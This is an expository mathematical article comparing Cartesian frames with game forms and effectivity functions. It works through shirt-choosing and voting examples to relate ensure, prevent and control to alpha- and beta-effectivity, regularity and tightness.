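# Cartesian frames compared with game forms and effectivity functions

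## What are game forms, effectivity functions and Cartesian frames?

Game forms, effectivity functions and Cartesian frames are mathematical descriptions of who can bring about what. A game form is a set of rules that fixes what each participant may do and which outcome follows from each combination of choices. An effectivity function leaves out the rules and lists only the results that they allow each group of participants to force. A Cartesian frame is a table in which an agent picks the row, its environment picks the column, and the entry where the two meet is the way the world turns out.

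Game forms and effectivity functions belong to social choice theory, the study of how individual choices or preferences combine into one collective result. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, published Cartesian frames in 2020 as a new way to think about agents. By then, social choice theorists had been working with tables of choices and outcomes for almost half a century. How much of Garrabrant's theory did they already have under other names, and what did they lack?

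A small example is enough to define all three notions. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, imagines two people who each own a white shirt and a blue shirt and must wear one of them. An outcome, meaning one complete way for things to turn out, consists of both colours, person 1's first. So wb is the outcome in which person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue, and the set of all outcomes is W = {ww, wb, bw, bb}. The two choose at the same moment, and neither can react to the other. With person 2 choosing the row, the table is this:

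| | Person 1 wears white | Person 1 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Person 2 wears white | ww | bw |
| Person 2 wears blue | wb | bb |

All four entries differ, so anyone who knows the outcome also knows both choices. Many tables lack that property.

### Game forms

A game form over a set W of outcomes has three parts:

- a set N of players, numbered 1 to n;
- for each player i, a non-empty set Σᵢ of strategies;
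- an outcome function g, which takes one strategy from each player and returns an element of W.

In the shirt example, N is {1, 2}, each player has the strategies "white" and "blue", and g puts the two colours side by side. An election is also a game form, with ballots as strategies and the winning candidate as the outcome. A strategy can be a single move or a whole plan with a response for every contingency, so one function g can describe even a procedure with many turns.

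A game form does not include preferences. Peleg turns it into a game by adding each player's ranking of the outcomes, so the same form can underlie very different games. If person 2 wants the shirts to match and person 1 wants them to differ, the shirt table becomes the game known as matching pennies, in which one of the two always wishes to have chosen otherwise. With other rankings, the same table becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players, each making their own best choice, end up worse off than they could have been.

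The philosopher Allan Gibbard defined game forms in 1973 to prove a theorem about voting. *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek 2009), a set of slides on his 1973 paper, quotes his definition of a game form as a scheme that "makes an outcome depend on individual actions of some specified sort". A voting scheme is a rule that takes a ranking of the candidates from each voter and returns a winner. A voter manipulates the scheme if a false ranking gets him an outcome he prefers to the one his honest ranking would have produced. Gibbard showed that every voting scheme with at least three possible outcomes is open to manipulation unless one voter is a dictator.

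Gibbard used game forms to prove his theorem about voting because they contain no notion of honesty. A game form doesn't specify which strategy sincerely expresses a given preference, so "manipulation" has no meaning until someone adds that information. A player can still have a dominant strategy, one that serves her at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other players do. Gibbard called a game form straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every ranking she might hold. He proved that a straightforward game form with at least three outcomes has a dictator, a player who can secure any outcome she likes by her own strategy alone. The theorem about voting follows, because if nobody could ever manipulate a voting scheme with at least three outcomes, an honest ballot would always be dominant, so the scheme would be a straightforward game form and would have a dictator.

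The shirt example has four outcomes and no dictator, since neither person can settle both colours. Gibbard's theorem therefore implies that it is not straightforward. For instance, person 2 has no dominant strategy if they want the shirts to match, because the right shirt depends on what person 1 puts on.

### Effectivity functions

An effectivity function records only the power a procedure gives people, which often matters more than the procedure's details. A coalition is any set of players, including a single player and the empty set. An effectivity function Eff assigns to each coalition K a family Eff(K) of subsets of W, where S is in Eff(K) when K can force the outcome to lie in S. The function has to list sets of outcomes because most coalitions can only narrow the outcome down. For example, person 2 can narrow W to {ww, bw} by wearing white, but person 1 decides between those two outcomes.

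For the two shirt-wearers, the complete list is short:

| Coalition | Sets into which it can force the outcome |
|---|---|
| Nobody | W |
| Person 1 | {ww, wb}, {bw, bb}, and every larger set that contains one of them |
| Person 2 | {ww, bw}, {wb, bb}, and every larger set that contains one of them |
| Both together | all 15 non-empty subsets of W |

Each person alone has seven sets: two pairs, the four sets of three outcomes, and W itself. Person 2 cannot force a match, {ww, bb}, because each row of the table holds one matching outcome and one mismatch. Peleg prints only the two pairs for each person. The larger sets have to be understood, for without them his example would break the last of the conditions that he places on every effectivity function. There are four:

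1. Eff(∅) = {W}. The empty coalition makes no choices, so all it can "force" is that something in W happens.
2. Eff(N) contains every non-empty subset of W. All the players together can bring about whatever they like.
3. The empty set is in no Eff(K). No coalition can arrange for there to be no outcome at all.
4. W is in every Eff(K). Whatever a coalition does, the outcome lies in W.

Peleg rightly regards the third and fourth conditions as obvious. The second has more content. It is a form of what social choice theorists call citizens' sovereignty, meaning that the whole society can bring about any outcome. For powers that come from a game form, the condition holds exactly when g reaches every element of W, because the players can jointly force {x} only if some combination of their strategies yields x. If we add to W a fifth outcome with two green shirts, which nobody owns, condition 2 fails.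 Condition 1 also looks odd then, since even the empty coalition could count on the outcome being one of the original four. Peleg avoids both problems by assuming that g reaches all of W.

Other works define effectivity functions differently. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) applies the term to any map from coalitions to families of outcome sets, with no conditions. *Beyond Ability* (2026), a work on the logic of power, starts from an equally general definition. To count as "playable", an effectivity function must then satisfy a list of conditions, including Peleg's third and fourth, which the work calls "liveness" and "safety".

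The four conditions don't involve strategies, so one can write down an effectivity function before anybody has designed a procedure, as Peleg does. He begins with a constitution, consisting of a set of rights, an assignment of those rights to groups, and a rule for which sets of outcomes a group may secure by using its rights. In the shirt example, the only right is to choose one's own shirt freely, and the table of powers above follows from it. He then looks for a game form that produces those powers, which he calls a representation. Simultaneous choice of shirts is one representation. In general there are many, and a society may pick whichever suits it.

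Deriving an effectivity function from a game form requires deciding what "can force" means. Under the usual standard, alpha-effectivity, a coalition can force the outcome into a set S if it has a single joint strategy that guarantees an outcome in S whatever everyone else does.

Effectivity functions have roots in two problems. The first was how to describe rights. In 1981 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed treating a right as a pair consisting of a group and a set of social states, his term for outcomes. As Peleg and Peters (2010) explain in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms*, the group has a legal claim that the final state lie in that set, and the collection of all such pairs is a rights-system. Under mild conditions a rights-system is an effectivity function. The second problem was voting in committees whose members can join forces. In *Cores of effectivity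 functions and implementation theory*, Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg (1982) used effectivity functions to describe the power of coalitions to block results. They wanted to know which distributions of power always leave at least one stable outcome, whatever the members' preferences. An outcome is stable, roughly, if no coalition has both the power and the wish to move away from it.

### Cartesian frames

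A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and the operation · combines an option a from A with an option e from E into an outcome a·e in W. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) describe a Cartesian frame as a generalised decision matrix. If person 2 is the agent, the shirt table is a Cartesian frame with A = {white, blue} for person 2 and E = {white, blue} for person 1. In this frame, white·blue is the outcome bw, because the operation takes the agent's option first while the outcome lists person 1's colour first.

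The same outcome may fill several cells. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway, in rain, cloud or sun, with numbers for how much she likes each result. The seaside row is 1, 5, 7 and the highway row is 5, 5, 5, so the outcome 5 occurs in four of the six cells. The "worlds" in W can be complete histories of the universe, coarse summaries or, as in this example, plain numbers.

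The interpretation of the options has shifted slightly over time. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the blog post that launched the theory, Garrabrant (2020) avoids the word "action" and describes the options as possible ways for the agent to be. The 2021 paper, written for philosophers, calls them acts. The columns can stand for the weather, other people's choices, or both.

Every frame has a dual, written C\*, which swaps the agent and the environment. Formally C\* = (E, A, ⋆), with e⋆a = a·e. In terms of the table, rows become columns and columns become rows, while each outcome stays with the same pair of choices. The dual of person 2's shirt frame is person 1's:

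| | Person 2 wears white | Person 2 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 wears white | ww | wb |
| Person 1 wears blue | bw | bb |

Taking the dual twice gives back the original frame. The two sides therefore play the same role in the definition, and only the reader's interpretation makes one of them an agent.

Garrabrant built frames to replace a standard picture of agency, in which an agent receives inputs from its environment and sends outputs back, step by step. His chief example of that picture is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which is wholly outside the world it acts on. Real agents are parts of the world and have parts of their own, and the boundary between an agent and its surroundings often depends on how we describe them. Garrabrant therefore took free choice among options as basic and set out to derive inputs, outputs and time from patterns in the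 table. The word "Cartesian" recalls both Descartes's soul, which is separate from the world, and the Cartesian product A × E, on which the operation · acts. The word "frame" reflects the fact that the same W can be divided into agent and environment in many ways. For example, a corporation can be the agent in one frame and its sales department the agent in another.

Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians already studied in category theory. Garrabrant renamed them because he had a particular interpretation in mind. The link with social choice theory is less explicit. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish their approach from it, partly on the grounds that frames concern actions while social choice theory concerns preferences. This distinction holds for their example, Arrow's theorem, which is about merging individual rankings into a group ranking, but not for game forms,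 which consist of actions and outcomes and contain no rankings.

### The same table twice

The first worked example in the slides by Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, makes the overlap easy to see. An agent either carries an umbrella (u) or does not (n). Independently, the environment supplies rain (r) or sun (s). There are four possible worlds, one for each combination:

| | Rain | Sun |
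|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

We can rename "umbrella" as person 2's white shirt and "no umbrella" as her blue one, and "rain" as person 1's white shirt and "sun" as his blue one. The four worlds ur, us, nr and ns then become ww, bw, wb and bb, each matching the corresponding cell of Peleg's table. Matching the umbrella with the blue shirt would have worked equally well, since with four distinct outcomes any pairing of rows with rows and columns with columns gives a consistent renaming.

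The stories differ in that person 1 has tastes and perhaps rights, while the weather has neither. But tastes and rights do not appear in the table, so the difference does not affect anything one can calculate from the table alone.

### A warning about letters

The two literatures use the letters A and E differently. In Peleg's paper, A is the set of outcomes and E is the effectivity function. In Garrabrant's work, A is the agent's set of options and E is the environment's.

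| | Peleg | Garrabrant | Notation from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of outcomes | A | W | W |
| Effectivity function | E | no symbol | Eff |
| Agent's options | Σ, with the player's number | A | A |
| Environment's options | the other players' strategies | E | E |
| Rule that yields the outcome | g | · | g for game forms, · for frames |

Peleg writes his fourth condition as A ∈ E(S), which a reader used to frames could misread as a claim that the agent belongs to its environment. S is a coalition in that formula, whereas Garrabrant uses S for a set of worlds. From here on, S and T are sets of outcomes and K is a coalition.

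Notation also varies within each literature. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) calls A the standard letter for outcomes and defines E as a function of two arguments, with E(K, B) = 1 when coalition K can force the outcome into the set B. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic* uses S for outcomes. *Beyond Ability* uses W for outcomes, as in a Cartesian frame, but still uses E for the effectivity function.

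## Is a Cartesian frame just a two-player game form?

As a mathematical object, a Cartesian frame is just a two-player game form, provided that both sides have at least one option. To turn a two-player game form into a Cartesian frame, we choose one player as the agent and read her strategies as A, the other player's strategies as E, and the outcome function as the operation ·. This keeps everything in the game form and adds only the choice of agent.

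The most literal match is in computer science work on concurrent games, where two players move at the same time. *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games* (2022) defines a game form by two strategy sets, an outcome set and an outcome function, which is Garrabrant's definition in different notation. It informally describes game forms as "two-dimensional tables with variables". *Sub-game optimal strategies in concurrent games with prefix-independent objectives* (2023) uses the same definition. In both papers, a game form becomes a game when the outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, which one player tries to raise and the other to lower.

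### Where the definitions part

Social choice theorists give every player at least one strategy. In a frame, A and E can be any sets, including the empty set, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* works out the consequences. An agent with no options can't force anything, not even that the outcome lies in W, because it has no row to choose. If the agent has options but the environment has none, the agent can vacuously force the outcome into any set, even the empty set, because there is no column in which it could fail. Peleg's fourth condition on effectivity functions excludes the first case, and his third excludes the second.

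Allowing these odd tables means the operations on frames work without exceptions. Garrabrant and colleagues define a frame for an agent that commits to choosing from a subset B of its options, and B may be empty. They also define the sum of two frames, in which the agent can choose any option of either original agent. The zero of this addition is the frame whose agent has no options and whose environment has exactly one.

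Some outcomes in W may also never occur in a frame's table. Garrabrant and colleagues call the set of outcomes that do occur the frame's image. Suppose person 2 commits to white. Her table shrinks to the single row ww, bw, but it is still a frame over all four outcomes, so we can compare it directly with the table she had before. Peleg assumes that g reaches all of W, which rules out frames like this one. But not every definition of a game form includes that assumption, and anyone who wants it to hold can restrict W to the image.

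The last difference, which the table does not show, is that both sides of a game form are players, whereas the environment of a frame, like the weather in the umbrella example, need not choose anything. Garrabrant suggests that the environment may represent the agent's uncertainty about which game it is playing, or about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". On that reading, each column is a function from options to outcomes. The column "person 1 wears white" sends white to ww and blue to wb, and it makes no difference whether anybody chose that function. Game theorists usually handle chance with probabilities, which a frame does not have. Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over the environment's options among the things still to be worked out.

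### From a frame to an ordinary game

Garrabrant saw the resemblance himself. His introduction has a part headed "Normal-Form Games", the normal form being the table in which game theorists write each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. Given a frame over W and a function p from W to some other set V, we can replace each entry a·e by p(a·e) and get a frame over V with the same options. Now let p(w) be a pair of numbers, the agent's utility in w and the environment's. If person 2 gets 1 when the shirts match and person 1 gets 1 when they differ, the shirt table turns into this, with person 2's number first:

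| | Person 1 wears white | Person 1 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Person 2 wears white | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Person 2 wears blue | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

This is the standard textbook version of matching pennies. Peleg takes the same step from a game form to a game, but with rankings instead of utilities. Garrabrant remarks in passing that it is "a bit weird" for an environment to have a utility function.

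He uses the comparison to point out that the pair (1, 0) is itself a coarse description of a world. It shows that person 2 is satisfied but no longer separates ww from bb. He also notes that normal-form games treat their two players symmetrically, which people rarely do with an agent and its environment. Garrabrant extends this symmetry to frames, where it becomes the dual.

His third point concerns time. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. The game's tree (its extensive form) shows who moves first and what the second player knows by then. The normal form is a table in which each of the second player's strategies is a plan covering every possible offer, and the order of moves is no longer explicit. Garrabrant starts from the same object as the social choice theorists, but he asks a different question, which is how much of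 the tree one can recover from the table after deleting all the labels. He describes much of his theory as "trying to infer extensive-form games from normal-form games".

### A frame for every coalition

A game form with more than two players does not have a single table of this kind, because we first have to say whose choices go on the rows. Any coalition K will do. Let A_K be the set of K's joint strategies, with one strategy for each member, and let E_K be the set of everyone else's. For a in A_K and e in E_K, let a·e be the outcome that g returns when we combine them. Call this frame C_K. A set of n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, so an n-player game form yields 2ⁿ frames. The shirt-wearers have four:

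| Coalition K | Size of table | Entries of C_K |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 row, 4 columns | ww, wb, bw, bb in one row |
| Person 1 | 2 rows, 2 columns | ww, wb / bw, bb |
| Person 2 | 2 rows, 2 columns | ww, bw / wb, bb |
| Both together | 4 rows, 1 column | ww, wb, bw, bb in one column |

The empty coalition has one row, because there is exactly one way for nobody to choose. It has no power, but it differs from an agent with an empty set of options, which would have no rows.

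The two middle frames are duals of each other, and so are the outer two. In every game form, the frame of the players outside K is C_K\*, the dual of K's frame, because those players choose from E_K and face A_K, and each pair of joint strategies still gives the same outcome. With three players there are eight frames, in four dual pairs.

What a single frame loses is the identity of the players on each side. Suppose three voters choose between x and y by majority. The frame of voter 1 is this, with the other two votes heading the columns:

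| | x and x | x and y | y and x | y and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 votes x | x | x | x | y |
| Voter 1 votes y | x | y | y | y |

Without its column headings, the table could equally describe a two-player game form in which a single opponent has four strategies. A frame separates the agent from everything else, but it doesn't specify how either side is divided internally. An n-player game form is therefore a frame together with a way of splitting the rows and columns into the separate choices of n people.

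### Games as Chu spaces before 2020

Lafont and Streicher connected games with Chu spaces, the mathematicians' name for such tables, before Garrabrant did. Their *Games semantics for linear logic* (1991) defined a game as a set of strategies, a set of "co-strategies" and an evaluation bracket that combines one of each, which is the data of a frame. They wanted a model of linear logic, in which a proof uses up its premises like resources. They also called the strategies vectors and the co-strategies forms. A linear form takes a vector and returns a number, so a vector space with its forms makes such a table. A topological space makes another, with its points as rows, its open sets as columns, and a 1 wherever the point lies in the set.

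Logicians' games of this sort had little to do with voters or committees. Hedges (2019) connected the two traditions in *The game semantics of game theory*, and presented the work as reuniting them. He groups any number of self-interested players as "the System", which plays against an "Environment". The System's goal is to play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The Environment's goal is to prevent that, and Garrabrant found the idea of an environment with a goal weird.

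The economist Stefano Vannucci came to Chu spaces from social choice. In *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces* (2004), he argued that virtually all the formats game theorists use to write down games can be presented as families of Chu spaces. He published an article on the same theme, *Game Formats as Chu Spaces*, in 2007, and extended the project in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (2024). In the 2024 paper, he finds it "somewhat curious" that logicians had described Chu spaces in the language of two-player games, cites Lafont and Streicher as an example, and says that this connection partly inspired him.

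The 2024 text is a University of Siena working paper, and none of the fourteen items in its reference list is by Garrabrant. The 2021 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, in turn, cites no work on game forms or effectivity functions. It cites only one general book on game theory, Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*, for its account of Arrow's theorem.

### What goes on the axes

Vannucci sorts the formats by how much of the rules they contain. An effectivity function contains coalitional rules, which specify "who can do what". A game form contains strategic rules, which add how, and a game tree contains extensive rules, which also add when. A Cartesian frame is at the same level as a game form. Garrabrant tries to work from a frame to the "when", while computing an effectivity function from it discards the "how".

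Each of the three formats gets its own Chu space, but none of these is a Cartesian frame. As Pratt (1999), in *Chu Spaces*, explains the general notion, a Chu space is a matrix whose entries may come from any fixed set. Garrabrant takes W as that set. Vannucci takes {0, 1} and lets the matrix classify things:

| Encoding | Rows | Columns | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frame | The agent's options | The environment's options | The resulting outcome |
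| Lafont and Streicher | Strategies | Co-strategies | The value of the bracket |
| Vannucci, coalitional | Coalitions | Families of outcome sets | 1 if the family is the coalition's full list of powers |
| Vannucci, strategic | Complete strategy profiles | Outcomes | 1 if the profile yields the outcome |
| Vannucci, extensive | Complete plays | Lotteries over outcomes | 1 if the play leads to the lottery |

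A strategy profile is a list with one strategy for every player. For the shirts there are four profiles and four outcomes, so the strategic encoding is a 4×4 matrix:

| Person 1, person 2 | ww | wb | bw | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White, blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, white | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coalitional matrix is far wider. Four outcomes have 16 subsets, and the matrix has one column for each of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 families of those subsets. Only four of its entries are 1s.

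Transposing a frame exchanges the agent and the environment, but transposing Vannucci's strategic matrix exchanges profiles and outcomes. The transpose of his matrix is therefore not a counterpart to the dual that relates a coalition to its opponents.

Vannucci, unlike Peleg, does not require the outcome function to reach every outcome, and this causes two problems in his paper. An unreached outcome gives a column of zeros, so two unreached outcomes give identical columns, which contradicts his remark that different outcomes always have different columns. His rule that the empty coalition can guarantee only the whole outcome set also fails, for the same reason that Peleg's first condition failed once W included the green shirts. Requiring the outcome function to reach every outcome, as Peleg does, removes both problems.

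### A test of Vannucci's arrows

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and the arrows determine which objects count as the same. Vannucci's arrow from one strategic game form to another consists of a map f on outcomes and a map g that takes each profile of the second form to a profile of the first. He also includes a map on players but does not tie it to the strategies. A profile s of the second form must yield f(x) exactly when g(s) yields x in the first. Must g also treat each player's strategies separately, so that player 1's strategy in g(s) depends only on player 1's strategy in s?

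A pair of 2×2 tables settles the matter. Let the only outcomes be "same" and "different". In the first game form the two people choose their shirts at the same moment:

| | Person 1 wears white | Person 1 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Person 2 wears white | same | different |
| Person 2 wears blue | different | same |

In the second, person 1 dresses first, and person 2 decides whether to copy him or to contrast with him:

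| | Person 1 wears white | Person 1 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Person 2 copies | same | same |
| Person 2 contrasts | different | different |

Let f leave both outcomes as they are. Then g only has to send each profile to one with the same outcome. Each table has two profiles that yield "same" and two that yield "different", so we can pair them one to one, and this pairing gives an arrow in each direction. For Vannucci the two forms are therefore isomorphic, that is, identical up to renaming. Renaming each person's strategies separately could not turn one table into the other, because the second table has constant rows and the first has no constant row or column.

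The two forms also distribute power differently. Person 2 can force a match alone in the second form, but nobody can in the first. Vannucci claims that the passage from a strategic game form to its alpha-effectivity function is a functor, a map between categories that respects arrows, but this fails on the definitions as he prints them. Functors send isomorphic objects to isomorphic objects, so these two isomorphic forms would need isomorphic effectivity functions. In Vannucci's sense, an isomorphism between effectivity functions matches coalitions one to one and keeps those with equal powers together. No such matching exists here, because two of the four coalitions, person 2 and the pair, can force either outcome in the second form, while only the pair can in the first. A requirement that g act on each player's strategies separately would rule out this counterexample.

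Arrows between frames treat rows and columns separately, so an isomorphism of frames renames the rows and, independently, the columns. It can't turn a table with no constant rows into one with two, so the two shirt procedures remain distinct. Within one side, however, frames are as permissive as Vannucci's profiles. If the agent is a coalition of two people, an isomorphism can rearrange their joint strategies in any way the entries allow, even if renaming each member's own strategies couldn't produce the same rearrangement.

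## What can an agent force, in the terms of each theory?

The frame C_K of a coalition K determines K's entry in an effectivity function. In Garrabrant's terms, a frame's agent can ensure some sets of outcomes, prevent some, and control those it can both ensure and prevent. His terms translate exactly into those of the older theory of effectivity functions, as long as we specify whether a coalition must choose without knowing the others' choices or may respond to them.

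### Choosing blind

In the notation of K's frame, the family of sets for which K is alpha-effective in Peleg's sense is

Eff_α(K) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A_K such that a·e ∈ S for every e in E_K}.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines three families for any frame C = (A, E, ·):

- Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A such that a·e ∈ S for every e in E};
- Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A such that a·e ∉ S for every e in E};
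- Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C).

The definition of Ensure is Peleg's condition with A and E in place of A_K and E_K. Since A_K and E_K are by definition the rows and columns of C_K, Eff_α(K) = Ensure(C_K) for every coalition K. Social choice theorists need no separate word for the family of sets an agent can prevent, because preventing S is the same as ensuring its complement W∖S.

Peleg has to set Eff(∅) = {W} separately, because his definition of alpha-effectivity covers only non-empty coalitions. The frame C_∅ needs no special rule, because it has a single row and, if g reaches all of W, then W is the only set that contains that whole row.

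S is ensurable exactly when it contains all the entries of some row, so person 2's powers are the sets that contain at least one of her two rows. Closure under supersets is one of the standard conditions on effectivity functions (monotonicity in the outcomes), and Garrabrant notes that it holds trivially for frames.

A coalition K never loses power by gaining a member, because each row of its table then splits into shorter rows, one for each of the newcomer's strategies, each lying inside the old one. In the shirt example, the empty coalition has the single row ww, wb, bw, bb. This row splits into two when person 2 joins, and those two split into four single cells when person 1 joins her.

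*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends Garrabrant's formulas to several agents, giving each its own Ensure, Prevent and Ctrl. The formula for one agent combines that agent's option with an environment option e and has no separate term for the other agents' options. The outcome depends on those options too, so e has to include them. On that reading, each agent's Ensure is the alpha-effectivity of the coalition containing only that agent.

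### Replying

Beta-effectivity reverses the order of the quantifiers:

Eff_β(K) = {S ⊆ W : for every e in E_K there is an a in A_K such that a·e ∈ S}.

Coalition K can reach S "by using an appropriate coordinated reply" to whatever its opponents do (Abdou 2013, *Interactive Governance. Power and Stability*), so it no longer needs one strategy that works against everything. In the table, every column must contain at least one entry in S.

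The set "same colour", {ww, bb}, shows the difference between alpha- and beta-effectivity. Person 2 is beta-effective for it because the column for person 1's white shirt contains ww and the column for his blue shirt contains bb. She is not alpha-effective for it because the shirt she needs depends on his, so she can be sure of matching him only if she dresses second.

Frames need no new concept for beta-effectivity, because we can read it off the dual. K fails to be beta-effective for S exactly when some column has no entry in S. That means there is an e in E_K such that a·e lies in W∖S for every a in A_K, so the players who choose the column can ensure W∖S. Their frame is C_K\*. Therefore:

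S ∈ Eff_β(K) if and only if W∖S ∉ Ensure(C_K\*).

Put differently, K can reach S by replying if and only if the others cannot prevent S. Person 1 can ensure seven of the 16 subsets of W, so person 2 is not beta-effective for the complements of those seven but is beta-effective for the other nine subsets. She can ensure seven of those nine outright. The other two are {ww, bb}, a match, and {wb, bw}, a mismatch.

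Beta-effectivity is a poor guide to what people can do at the same time. Person 2 is beta-effective for a match and person 1 is beta-effective for a mismatch, but each has to reply last to get their outcome, and they can't both do that. Abdou calls a coalition winning if it can achieve any alternative it chooses by a coordinated response. If the only outcomes are "same" and "different", each person is a winning coalition on their own by this definition. This oddity doesn't arise in a majority vote, because a majority can fix its ballots in advance and get the candidate it wants whatever the minority does.

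### Why the two sides' powers never clash

Alpha-effective powers, by contrast, are always compatible. Suppose K can ensure S and the other players can ensure T. Then some row a lies entirely in S and some column e lies entirely in T. The cell a·e is in both the row and the column, so it belongs to both sets:

If S ∈ Ensure(C) and T ∈ Ensure(C\*), then S ∩ T ≠ ∅.

Vannucci calls this property regularity. *Beyond Ability* uses a different version, in which the others cannot enforce W∖S if K can enforce S. The two versions agree whenever the powers are closed under supersets, because a set T disjoint from S lies inside W∖S. *Beyond Ability* derives regularity from two other conditions on effectivity functions, but in a frame the proof needs only a single cell. The proof also covers frames in which one side has no options, because that side cannot ensure anything.

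Regularity also implies that every alpha-effective set is beta-effective. If K can ensure S, the others cannot ensure W∖S, so K is beta-effective for S by the criterion we just derived.

In one of Garrabrant's examples, regularity rules out all control. He adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born and both entries are the same outcome m. The environment can therefore ensure {m}. By regularity, every set the agent can ensure must contain m, and every set it can prevent must exclude m. Control requires a set that the agent can both ensure and prevent, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning that it carries an umbrella unless the meteor strikes.

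### Tight game forms

Regularity means that K can't ensure a set S if the other players can ensure W∖S, but it's possible that neither guarantee holds. A game form is tight if, for every coalition K and every set S, K can ensure S or the others can ensure W∖S.

Tightness has several equivalent definitions in the literature. *Solvability of Two-Player Game Forms with Infinite Sets of Strategies* defines it as equality of the alpha- and beta-effectivity functions. The equivalence follows from the dual formula, because K is beta-effective for S exactly when the others cannot ensure W∖S. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* calls the form tight if its effectivity function, with values 0 and 1, is self-dual, meaning that replacing K by the other players and S by its complement always changes the value. Peleg calls an effectivity function "maximal" if,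 whenever K cannot force S, the others can force W∖S.

*Beyond Ability* calls the full maximality property alpha-duality. It uses "N-maximality" for a condition that concerns only the empty coalition and the coalition of everybody. Every game form satisfies N-maximality, because in a table with one row or one column, neither side's reply can depend on what the other side did.

With finitely many outcomes, we can test for tightness by counting. By regularity, the number of sets K can ensure plus the number the others can ensure is at most the number of subsets of W, and the form is tight if the two are equal for every K. For the shirts, the sum is 7 + 7 = 14, two short of 16, so the form is not tight. The shortfall again comes from {ww, bb} and {wb, bw}. In a majority vote between x and y with three voters, one voter can ensure only {x, y}, while the other two can ensure all three non-empty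 sets. The sum is 1 + 3 = 4, the number of subsets of {x, y}. The empty coalition and the coalition of everybody also give 1 + 3, so majority voting is tight.

*On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (2022) states tightness in terms of reply rules. One rule assigns a row to each column, and the other assigns a column to each row. The form is tight if, for every such pair of rules, there is an outcome that both rules can produce. In the shirt example, suppose person 2's rule is to copy and person 1's rule is to contrast. Copying produces only ww and bb, and contrasting produces only wb and bw, so the form is not tight.

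This test agrees with the definition by alpha and beta:

1. If the row player is beta- but not alpha-effective for S, she has a reply in S to every column, and her opponent has a reply outside S to every row. The resulting rules have no outcome in common.
2. If two rules have no outcome in common, let S be the set of outcomes that the row player's rule produces. She can reach S by replying to any column, but she can't ensure it, because her opponent's rule takes every row outside S.

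*More on discrete convexity* (2023) uses a theorem of Shapley's to show that every non-tight game form with finitely many rows and columns contains one of three minimal non-tight forms, all of them 2×2. All three can be made from the shirt table. The first is the table itself, with four different outcomes. In the second, ww and bb are merged into one outcome, "same". In the third, wb and bw are also merged, into "different". None of these tables has a constant row or column, and a 2×2 table that has one is always tight.

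The reduction to 2×2 tables also has a direct proof for two players. If the row player cannot ensure S and the column player cannot ensure W∖S, then every row has an entry outside S and every column has an entry inside S.

1. Take a row a with as many entries in S as any other row has. It has an entry outside S in some column e.
2. Column e has an entry in S, say in row a′. If a′ also had an entry in S wherever a does, it would have more of them than a, which is impossible.
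3. So there is a column e′ in which a has an entry in S and a′ does not.

Rows a and a′ and columns e and e′ form a 2×2 table with one diagonal in S and the other outside it. No row or column is constant, so the table is one of the three.

The converse fails. If we add a row of "same" and a row of "different" to the third table, the row player can ensure either outcome and the form becomes tight, although the 2×2 table is still inside it. Game theorists care about tightness mainly because it is connected with equilibria, which involve preferences.

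### Vetoes and having the say

Peleg says that a player vetoes an outcome x if she has a strategy that prevents x whatever the others do. In a frame, this means that {x} is preventable or, equivalently, that W∖{x} is ensurable. Person 2 can veto each of the four outcomes, but not all at once, because choosing white rules out only wb and bb, and choosing blue rules out only ww and bw.

A single veto is the least power a player can have. If she can ensure some set smaller than W, that set leaves out an outcome x, and by closure under larger sets she can also ensure W∖{x}. Peleg calls a constitution minimally liberal if at least two people can each ensure some set smaller than W. He claims that this is equivalent to at least two people each having a veto in every game form that represents the constitution. The proof, which he leaves to the reader, uses the closure step above.

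Having the say is a stronger power than a veto. We can treat a yes-or-no question as the set S of outcomes in which the answer is yes. An agent has the say if she can guarantee either answer, that is, if S is controllable. Person 2 controls {ww, bw}, the question of whether her own shirt is white. Adding outcomes to a controllable set can make it uncontrollable, whereas an ensurable set always stays ensurable. If we add wb to {ww, bw}, person 2 can still ensure the larger set, but to prevent it she would have to force bb on her own, which she can't do.

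| Social choice theory | In the frame of K | What to look for in the table |
|---|---|---|
| K is alpha-effective for S | S ∈ Ensure(C_K) | A row inside S |
| K is beta-effective for S | W∖S ∉ Ensure(C_K\*) | An entry from S in every column |
| K can veto x | {x} ∈ Prevent(C_K) | A row without x |
| K has the say on S | S ∈ Ctrl(C_K) | One row inside S and one row outside it |
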